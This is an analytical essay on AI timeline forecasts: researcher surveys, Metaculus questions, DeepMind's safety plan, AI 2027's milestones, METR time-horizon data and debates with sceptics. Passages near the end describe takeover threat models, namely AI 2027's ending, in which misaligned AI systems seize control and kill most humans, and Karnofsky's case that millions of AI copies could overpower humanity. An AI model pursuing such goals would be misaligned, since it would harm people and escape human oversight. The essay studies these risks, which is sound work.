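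According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters with very different dates for human-level AI can therefore agree about the next year's benchmarks. They disagree about how much a high score implies about everything else, and a year of accurate predictions about scores doesn't settle that.

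### Two dates for nearly the same threshold

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some predicted when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, meaning machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

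| Year of survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of all occupations being automatable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These figures are now old, and opinions were already changing quickly when they were collected. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, mentions a 2024 wave with results "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

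Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues use the same name for a far higher threshold, doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The AI Futures Project uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which covers only cognitive tasks. The three dates for HLMI, 2040, 2047 and 2030, therefore refer to different thresholds and can't be read as a trend in expert opinion.

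#### Why the gap is mostly an effect of framing

The organisers randomly assigned 1,714 researchers to the tasks question and 774 to the occupations question. With groups this large, it is very unlikely that one contained a much larger share of optimists by chance. Few people skipped questions they disliked, since AI Impacts found that an average of 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. The difference in answers must therefore come mainly from the questions.

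The tasks milestone and the occupations milestone are almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. The occupations milestone should therefore come no later than the tasks milestone, but the researchers' forecasts put it 69 years later.

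The conflict is plainer in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) lists separately for each version of the question in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median respondent asked about tasks gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 50 years.

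Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people predicted when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon at work may make full automation seem much further away than thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

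In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may also have misread the occupations question. They might have pictured physical work only when they thought about jobs, or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines. If so, they had a different threshold in mind from the one in the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the second mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

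Framing can change the answers even when the threshold is the same. Half of the researchers estimated the year by which a milestone would have a given chance, such as 50 per cent, of being reached. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within a given number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the averaged answers are not an accurate guide to the future.

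#### Quoting one answer

An argument that cites 2047, the survey's date for tasks, and then discusses the automation of all jobs doesn't switch thresholds in any important way, because the two milestones are so similar. But it leaves out the survey's date for occupations, which is very different. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

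Sceptics can be selective in the other direction. A commenter on the online essay *The case for AGI by 2030*, who thought experts were much more conservative than AI companies, cited only the 2116 date.

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as versions of one question and giving them equal weight. With this and some other changes to the method, he gets a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Combining the questions prevents people from choosing the date they prefer, but it works only to the extent that respondents understood both questions in the same way. He is only moderately confident that it is an improvement.

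The single combined date also hides how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Adamczewski therefore recommends giving at least two points on the curve. In an argument about risk, it would be better still to quote both questions word for word, with their answers.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

The survey also included questions about what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These questions bear on whether AI would progress from human level to superintelligence.

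| Outcome | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

About 300 researchers answered each question. Combining the second row with the forecast for tasks gives at least a 5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.1) that vastly superhuman AI will exist by 2049, and at least a 30 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.6) by 2077. Starting from the occupations forecast instead moves the 30 per cent date to 2146. The choice between these two ways of asking about human-level AI therefore shifts the date by 69 years, more than twice the thirty-year lag.

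Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave medians similar to those of the 2023 researchers, but started from a much less capable machine. The 2023 researchers started from one that already does everything better than human workers, so they were predicting only how long the step from better to vastly better would take. It is a little surprising that they didn't expect this shorter step to take less time.

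Some of the researchers judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress might then become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that this argument had "about even" odds of being broadly correct. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an explosion overall but thought there was a substantial chance of one. These answers support neither expecting superintelligence within two years of human-level AI nor dismissing the idea.

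### Forecasts from many people with different definitions

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions from many users on questions with fixed criteria. Two of its questions are about "general" AI, but their criteria differ considerably.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when a single system will be able to do four things: pass a fairly easy kind of Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that it is a person, score at least 90 per cent on a set of language puzzles, do as well as a good student on the mathematics section of a school exam, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play.

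The question about "general" AI is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives the criteria in full:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send text, images and audio.
- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
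- It averages at least 90 per cent on a set of questions from many fields, with no field below 75 per cent.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

| Metaculus question | Late October 2025 | Mid-2026 | Range in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
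| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.8 | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 |

Between the two dates, the forecast for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the forecast for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks. A headline saying that forecasters now expected AGI much sooner would have been accurate only for the general AI question.

The Metaculus forecast of November 2030 for general AI and the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 are for different thresholds, so the two groups could agree about how AI will progress. All of the Metaculus tasks are short, so a system might pass every test and still be unable to run a project for a month. A system could also replace most office workers but fail the Metaculus tests because it was bad at building model cars, which is physical work that the LEAP definition leaves out. Meeting one threshold doesn't guarantee meeting the other,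 so neither date puts a limit on the other.

Forecasters predict how long after the *weak* threshold superintelligence will arrive. Adding the median lag of 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. In October 2025, the same calculation put superintelligence about three years before general AI. This doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts are inconsistent. Adding medians is imprecise, especially when estimates of the lag range from 8 to 117 months, and only 357 people predicted the lag, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. A superintelligent system might also arrive before a robot that could build the car. But the forecasts don't show the order implied by the names, from weak AGI to general AI to superintelligence.

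Users of the site also put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 per cent. Anyone combining that figure with the September 2027 date would first have to check that "AGI" in the extinction question meant weak AGI.

#### A tracker with a shared definition

In other cases, someone puts existing forecasts on one chart. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows how the forecasts of 14 people and groups, along with the Metaculus community, changed between 2023 and April 2026. The forecasters include the AI 2027 team, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and prominent sceptics of early dates. The chart uses one definition of AGI, under which machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

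FutureSearch admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters and says that it included everyone whose definition seemed close enough. Metaculus is clearly a poor fit if its entry refers to the question about general AI, because that question involves building a model car, which isn't purely cognitive labour. The tracker's title fits even less well, because it refers to *all* cognitive labour while the definition requires only *most* of it, and the last few per cent could take years.

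These differences matter less for the tracker's main finding, that every forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The direction is clear even though the definitions differ, provided that each forecaster kept the same definition between forecasts. But we can't use the chart to estimate when most cognitive labour will be automatable, because its dates refer to different thresholds and their average wouldn't be a forecast for any one of them.

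*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that forecast dates have moved earlier across many definitions, but that the dates are very sensitive to the definition and method. It also warns against blaming definitions for all of the disagreement, because people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

That study defines AGI as systems that can do *most* economically valuable work, but it uses the researchers' date of 2047 for machines that can do every task. This isn't necessarily an error, because a machine that can do every task can also do most valuable work. An even chance of the first by 2047 therefore means at least an even chance of the second. For AGI as the study defines it, the researchers' date for even odds would be 2047 at the latest, and could be much earlier.

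### Forecasts in Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI. It concentrates on "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level on the scale by Morris and colleagues, because they expect many of the most severe risks to emerge at that level. It leaves new risks from superintelligence to later work. The forecast needed for these plans therefore concerns the same threshold as the danger they are meant to prevent.

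They argue that a broad range of dates for Exceptional AGI is plausible, including dates before 2030. In support, they list existing forecasts and describe the threshold each one uses, noting that the definitions differ. Besides the survey of researchers, the recent ones include forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and of when AI will pass a Turing test devised by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

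| Forecast | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | Fooling at least two of three judges in two-hour interviews | 80% by 2029 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2043 |
| Davidson, 2021 | Doing virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money | 8% by 2036 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |

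The Turing test forecast is one of the weakest examples of support for short timelines, though Shah and colleagues call it perhaps the best. To pass, a system has to talk like a human, and most humans are not at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in anything. A system could therefore pass without being more than a mediocre scientist, and even a brilliant one could fail by answering too fast. The 80 per cent figure is almost no evidence about Exceptional AGI unless we add a premise connecting it to passing the test.

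The forecasts of transformative AI are more relevant, but they define it by its effects. Cotra's estimate of a 15 per cent chance by 2030 supports a similar chance of Exceptional AGI only if AI would need to be that capable to transform the economy. A very large number of cheaper, less skilled systems might be enough to do so.

The survey of researchers offers better support than the Turing test, though Shah and colleagues don't quote the relevant figure. The researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027. If "human workers" includes the best ones, such machines would easily count as Exceptional AGI, so the chance of Exceptional AGI by 2027 would be at least 10 per cent. This inference needs no bridging premise because it goes from a higher threshold to a lower one.

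They also leave out the occupations question, which would have weakened this support. The researchers who answered it did not give full automation a 10 per cent chance until 2037. But those who estimated its chance within ten years gave an average of 6 per cent, although Adamczewski reports that the median was zero. So a minority took early dates seriously even with the less favourable wording.

Shah and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because they claim only that Exceptional AGI is plausible by 2030, not that it is likely. They add that predicting new technology is hard. They use the conclusion to justify working on safety measures that developers could apply to current systems at short notice, instead of relying on research that might take decades. Even a 5 or 10 per cent chance would be a good reason to have such measures ready. Anyone who used the 80 per cent forecast to argue that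 AI capable of severe harm will probably exist by 2030 would need to explain why a machine that can pass for human in a two-hour interview would also outperform 99 per cent of skilled adults.

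## The chain of milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI advances from the chatbots of that year to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project did most of the work. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. It comes with forecasts that define several levels of ability on the way to superintelligence and estimate how long each step will take, rather than giving a single date for an undefined "AGI".

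### The milestones and the time between them

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland divides the argument into two steps. First, AI could fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027. Second, AI could become broadly better than humans within months or a year after that, because automated coders would speed up the research that produces their successors.

The forecasts published with the scenario break the second step into smaller ones. The speed-up in the last column is how many times faster AI software improves than it would if humans did all the research.

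| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human engineer but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 |
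| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The timetable depends heavily on these speed-ups. At five times the human pace, the five months from March to August contain about two years of ordinary progress. Three months at 25 times contain about six years, and one month at 250 times contains about 21. AI 2027 therefore assumes that human researchers would need at least 29 years to get from the first milestone to the last. If the speed-up stayed at five, the same progress would take nearly six years, and superintelligence would not arrive until about 2033.

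The catastrophe in the scenario requires more than superintelligence. In the ending the forecasters thought more likely, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and builds AI systems with goals of their own. By 2030 those systems run almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. They wait that long because they first need robots and factories that can keep them going without people. The scenario places this build-up in an "industrial explosion" in 2028. It also relies on a separate claim about the systems' goals, which Lifland calls very hard to predict. He recalls the team giving the particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. In the other ending, the company slows down and succeeds in giving its systems safe goals, partly by luck.

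Lifland says the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years for AI to automate basically all human work, but the forecasters didn't think this was as likely as not to happen by then. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. The most likely year for an event can come well before the median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

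### How METR measures task length

For the first step, from the systems of 2025 to full coding automation, the forecasters relied on measurements by METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains the idea. METR's researchers collect software tasks and record how long each one takes a skilled professional, or estimate the time if nobody has done the task. They then give the same tasks to AI agents. The agents succeed at nearly all the tasks that take people less than a minute, and at fewer and fewer of the longer ones. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

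Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is called the 50 per cent time horizon. The chance is 80 per cent when (*t*/*h*)^β equals one-quarter. If *h* is 14 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is 3.5 hours when β is 1 and about 1.4 hours when β is 0.6.

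An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 14 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 14 hours. This doesn't mean that the agent works for 14 hours or finishes half of each task. An employer would usually want much better odds. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks, all of which have to succeed, and nobody corrects the agent's mistakes. If each task has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the project has a 3 per cent chance. At 80 per cent per task, it has a 33 per cent chance.

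METR's human times also include only people who succeed at the task, a point made by Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland. If one person in 10,000 could do a set of tasks in an hour and everyone else failed, an AI system that succeeded at 30 per cent of them would be far better than people are on average, yet its 50 per cent horizon on those tasks would be less than an hour.

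According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. It has since grown faster. In the interview, Filan gives the latest figure as 14 hours, and Lifland thinks it was about two hours a year earlier, which would mean it doubled about every four months. By then, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models.

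### From a trend to a date for automated coding

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the original forecasts, calls the first milestone the Automated Coder. An AI system qualifies if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, so a company with an Automated Coder might still keep its engineers. The original scenario's superhuman coder is a similar but slightly higher threshold.

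The definition of an Automated Coder does not include a time horizon. Engineers work on the same code for years, remember why colleagues made certain choices, and find out what other teams need. An agent that could reliably finish month-long tasks with clear instructions might or might not replace them. The forecaster also has to decide whether time horizons will keep doubling at the same rate. The table starts from a horizon of 14 hours and compares a constant doubling time of seven months with one that gets 10 per cent shorter at each doubling.

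| Horizon needed | Doublings needed | Wait if every doubling takes 7 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.6 | 25 months | 22 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.2 | 50 months | 37 months |
| Ten working years | 10.5 | 73 months | 47 months |
| Unlimited | No finite number | Never | 70 months |

The choice between the two trends hardly matters for a horizon of a month but matters a great deal for a horizon of ten years. Under the trend with a shrinking doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite within six years.

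Lifland thinks the trend will speed up in this way. He expects AI eventually to beat the best human at essentially every task, however long. Its success rate would then stay at or above 50 per cent at every task length, so its horizon would be infinite, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. He also thinks going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year ones takes few new skills, since someone who can plan, notice mistakes and change course for one century can probably do so for five centuries. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones, by contrast, takes many separate skills.

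This is a reasonable argument that the trend will speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that this will happen in the 2020s. Filan asks why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland answers that he mostly used his own judgement about how hard the successive jumps are, and gave some weight to fitting past data. He admits that his belief in an eventual speed-up depends little on the data so far. He names the shape of the curve and the ability needed for automated coding as the method's two big limitations.

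The main published criticism concerns the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If the date depends so much on an assumption about future doublings, evidence about today's systems can hardly settle it. The criticism is compatible with early automation, since METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters, still gives an early date. But that date is for a different threshold, 99 per cent automation of AI research, so we can't use it to correct a date for the Automated Coder.

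### How the forecasters changed their minds

The December 2025 model forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the original model did. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The new model's milestone, the Automated Coder, is also slightly easier to reach than the original's superhuman coder, so the difference in dates, if anything, understates how much the project's view changed.

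The December model also puts much more weight on an accelerating trend. The original gave a 45 per cent chance each to a constant and a shrinking doubling time, and 10 per cent to a growing one. In the new model, Lifland gives about 90 per cent to a shrinking one. The new model also ties the time horizon to the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data, rather than to the calendar date, so the trend slows if investment slows.

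By the middle of 2026, the team no longer relied mainly on time horizons. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is *U* now, the excess doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *A*, the wait in months is

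*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, the Automated Coder arrives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months after mid-2026, in spring 2028. If it required an uplift of 40, it would arrive only about five months later, so the date is much less sensitive to the choice of threshold than it was with time horizons.

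The wait is more sensitive to the uplift that AI already provides, which nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who find AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. If the uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 and everything else stays the same, the wait grows from 21 months to nearly four years.

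The forecasters also compared the scenario with actual events and judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They moved their dates for the Automated Coder slightly earlier again. But they clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who quotes these dates as plain predictions leaves out the possibility that a government or a company slows development down.

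### From writing code to doing research

An Automated Coder does only part of an AI researcher's job. Someone also has to choose which experiments are worth the computing power and decide what the results mean, a skill researchers call taste. AI 2027 therefore needs another premise to get from the first milestone to the second.

OpenAI has a similar sequence of goals with lower thresholds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target without having the scenario's superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human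 at everything in the field.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

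These rates are well below what METR's time horizon might lead us to expect. Months earlier, the best model had a 50 per cent horizon of 14 hours on METR's tasks, yet OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person and doesn't count a success that needed help. But the gap is a reason not to treat a horizon on benchmark tasks as a horizon for research in general. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

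The 46 per cent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it doesn't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks suit the agents. The figure could also understate progress if researchers gave better agents harder work.

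The differences between kinds of work are at least as informative. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The second kind is programming, so even the first milestone was not yet complete across the company. An average of the two rates would be a poor guide to the pace of research, because the slowest parts of the work limit the whole, as the bottleneck formula implies. OpenAI likewise says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the important bottlenecks.

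Research taste may be one of them, but the evidence is mixed. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' judgement. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks whose answers researchers can check.

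#### Whether research has become faster

Success at tasks matters to the argument only if it speeds up progress. The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year.

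In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up software progress 1.5 times in early 2026 and five times by March 2027. METR's estimate of 1.9 for October 2026 falls between the two, but it measures something slightly different. It compares Anthropic's recent progress on benchmarks with its earlier progress, rather than with what its researchers would now achieve without AI. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

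A roughly twofold speed-up is good evidence that the feedback loop exists, but much weaker evidence for the later steps, which need 25-fold and 250-fold speed-ups. Those steps also face the objections to an intelligence explosion, such as that ideas get harder to find and that computing power is limited. Lifland accepts that software research has diminishing returns, and says the forecasters are very uncertain about how the loop will play out.

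He adds that if coding automation comes early, the later steps are likely to be easier too, because early arrival would mean that it needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people expected. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the steps can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by 2028, and a 30 per cent chance overall that superintelligence follows any Automated Coder within a year. Multiplying these gives 12 per cent. But if the second chance is 50 per cent when the coder arrives by 2028, the chance of both is 20 per cent.

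### The joint essay with the sceptics

The best-known opponents of AI 2027 are Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, they and the scenario's three main writers published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

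The group observed that people's different uses of "strong AGI" had caused substantial confusion. They defined it as systems that match or beat the best people at learning, adapting, handling unfamiliar situations, working on their own and coordinating with one another. Such systems can do practically anything a person can, just as well but faster and at lower cost. The essay calls them "humans in the cloud" for short.

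With that definition, both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another, and when it automates part of AI research, the parts not yet automated slow down the rest. They also agreed that AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. This second point follows almost directly from the definition, because a system that adapts at least as well as top humans would also be better at moving to any new work that appeared, leaving people with no other work to move to.

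A reader asked below the essay whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60 or 70 per cent of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the creative ideas. The essay implies that it would, because research would speed up but not dramatically. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 are compatible with such a situation, so they don't show that either side is wrong.

#### What they still disagree about

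The two sides expect strong AGI at very different times. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033 at the time of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The disagreement about dates reflects a disagreement about how anyone could build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can produce strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by training ever larger language models. They see it as a property of a system together with its environment, and think it would develop only through long real-world use. Their main example is self-driving cars. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could put them on more roads only as the cars became safer.

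AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the delay therefore comes from how much data present AI systems need, and that their data efficiency could improve like any other skill. The example shows that learning to drive need not take decades, but not that developers will soon build machines that learn as efficiently as teenagers. A teenager has also already spent about 16 years learning how people and objects move. The example is less relevant to drug trials or economic policy, where even a fast learner has to wait for the results.

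Slow adoption by the wider economy is a smaller obstacle for AI 2027 than it first seems because, as AI Futures Project points out, the scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own latest models and face little regulation, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside one of them while hospitals, for example, were still testing older software.

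Both sides expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science already looks too cautious. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results produced by an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The prediction about jobs may still prove right, since producing new mathematics doesn't require the reliability and adaptability that strong AGI does.

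#### The passage from most jobs to nearly all jobs

In a footnote to the agreement that AI is normal until strong AGI, the AI 2027 side says they expect AI to become less normal as it approaches strong AGI. If AI equals the best people at "many/most jobs" long before it equals them at "~all jobs", they think it might stop being normal before strong AGI arrives.

The footnote shows why the time between the two thresholds matters. The difference between them would hardly matter if that time were three months, but if it were 15 years, the world would have machines that equalled the best people at most jobs but not all for that long. The remaining jobs might be too few, or too hard to learn, for everyone who needed one. Someone who thinks this would be enough to end normality is offering a sufficiency bridge from a lower threshold, and needs evidence about workers and institutions as well as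 about AI.

Once both sides had defined strong AGI, neither could win by changing its meaning, but they can still be wrong about a step in the chain. Success at METR's tasks may be a poor predictor of performance on whole programming jobs, automated programmers may lack the judgement to run a research project, and automated research may stall without data from the outside world. Evidence can bear on each question separately, but much of it may arrive late. The joint essay came from a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Its authors have since been working on measurements that could distinguish their two predicted futures before either arrives.

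## Arguments that danger does not need superintelligence

In AI 2027, AI is already superintelligent by the time nearly everyone dies. Other writers argue that much weaker AI would be dangerous enough. If they are right, the charge of equivocation fails, but they have to specify what level of capability is enough and what else must happen for disaster to follow.

### Better than the best person or better than everybody together

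Introductions to AI risk often start with the argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so superhuman machines would dominate humans. The standard case is that superhuman AI would probably have goals, that these goals would probably be very bad for people, and that systems with such goals would take control of the future. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in this reasoning. Grace uses "superhuman" for a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

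Grace doubts that being a little better than the best human is enough for the last step. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. His advantage comes from what millions of other people have discovered, built and organised. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace says anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman machine to invent even better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

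"Superhuman" therefore means "better than any one person" in the forecast and "better than human society" in the account of the danger. For a few tasks, the two meanings are equivalent. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, a machine that solves one of difficulty 10 has outperformed all of them together, even if it is only slightly better than the best. But most large projects also need many workers, equipment and time, so the two meanings still differ for them.

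The word's standard of comparison also changes, because people will have AI tools of their own. A machine that easily beats an unaided human may barely beat a human with good software. On some tasks, machines have little room to improve on people. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room for improvement in the areas that matter, but calls this an open question. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

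### Hundreds of millions of copies

A factor of a hundred thousand is less reassuring if the machine's owner can run a hundred thousand copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He considers an AI system that can do anything a remote worker can do from a computer but is not fundamentally more intelligent than people.

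Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. The number of years for which a developer could run one copy, using as much computation as the training took, is

computation for training / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, three thousand times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

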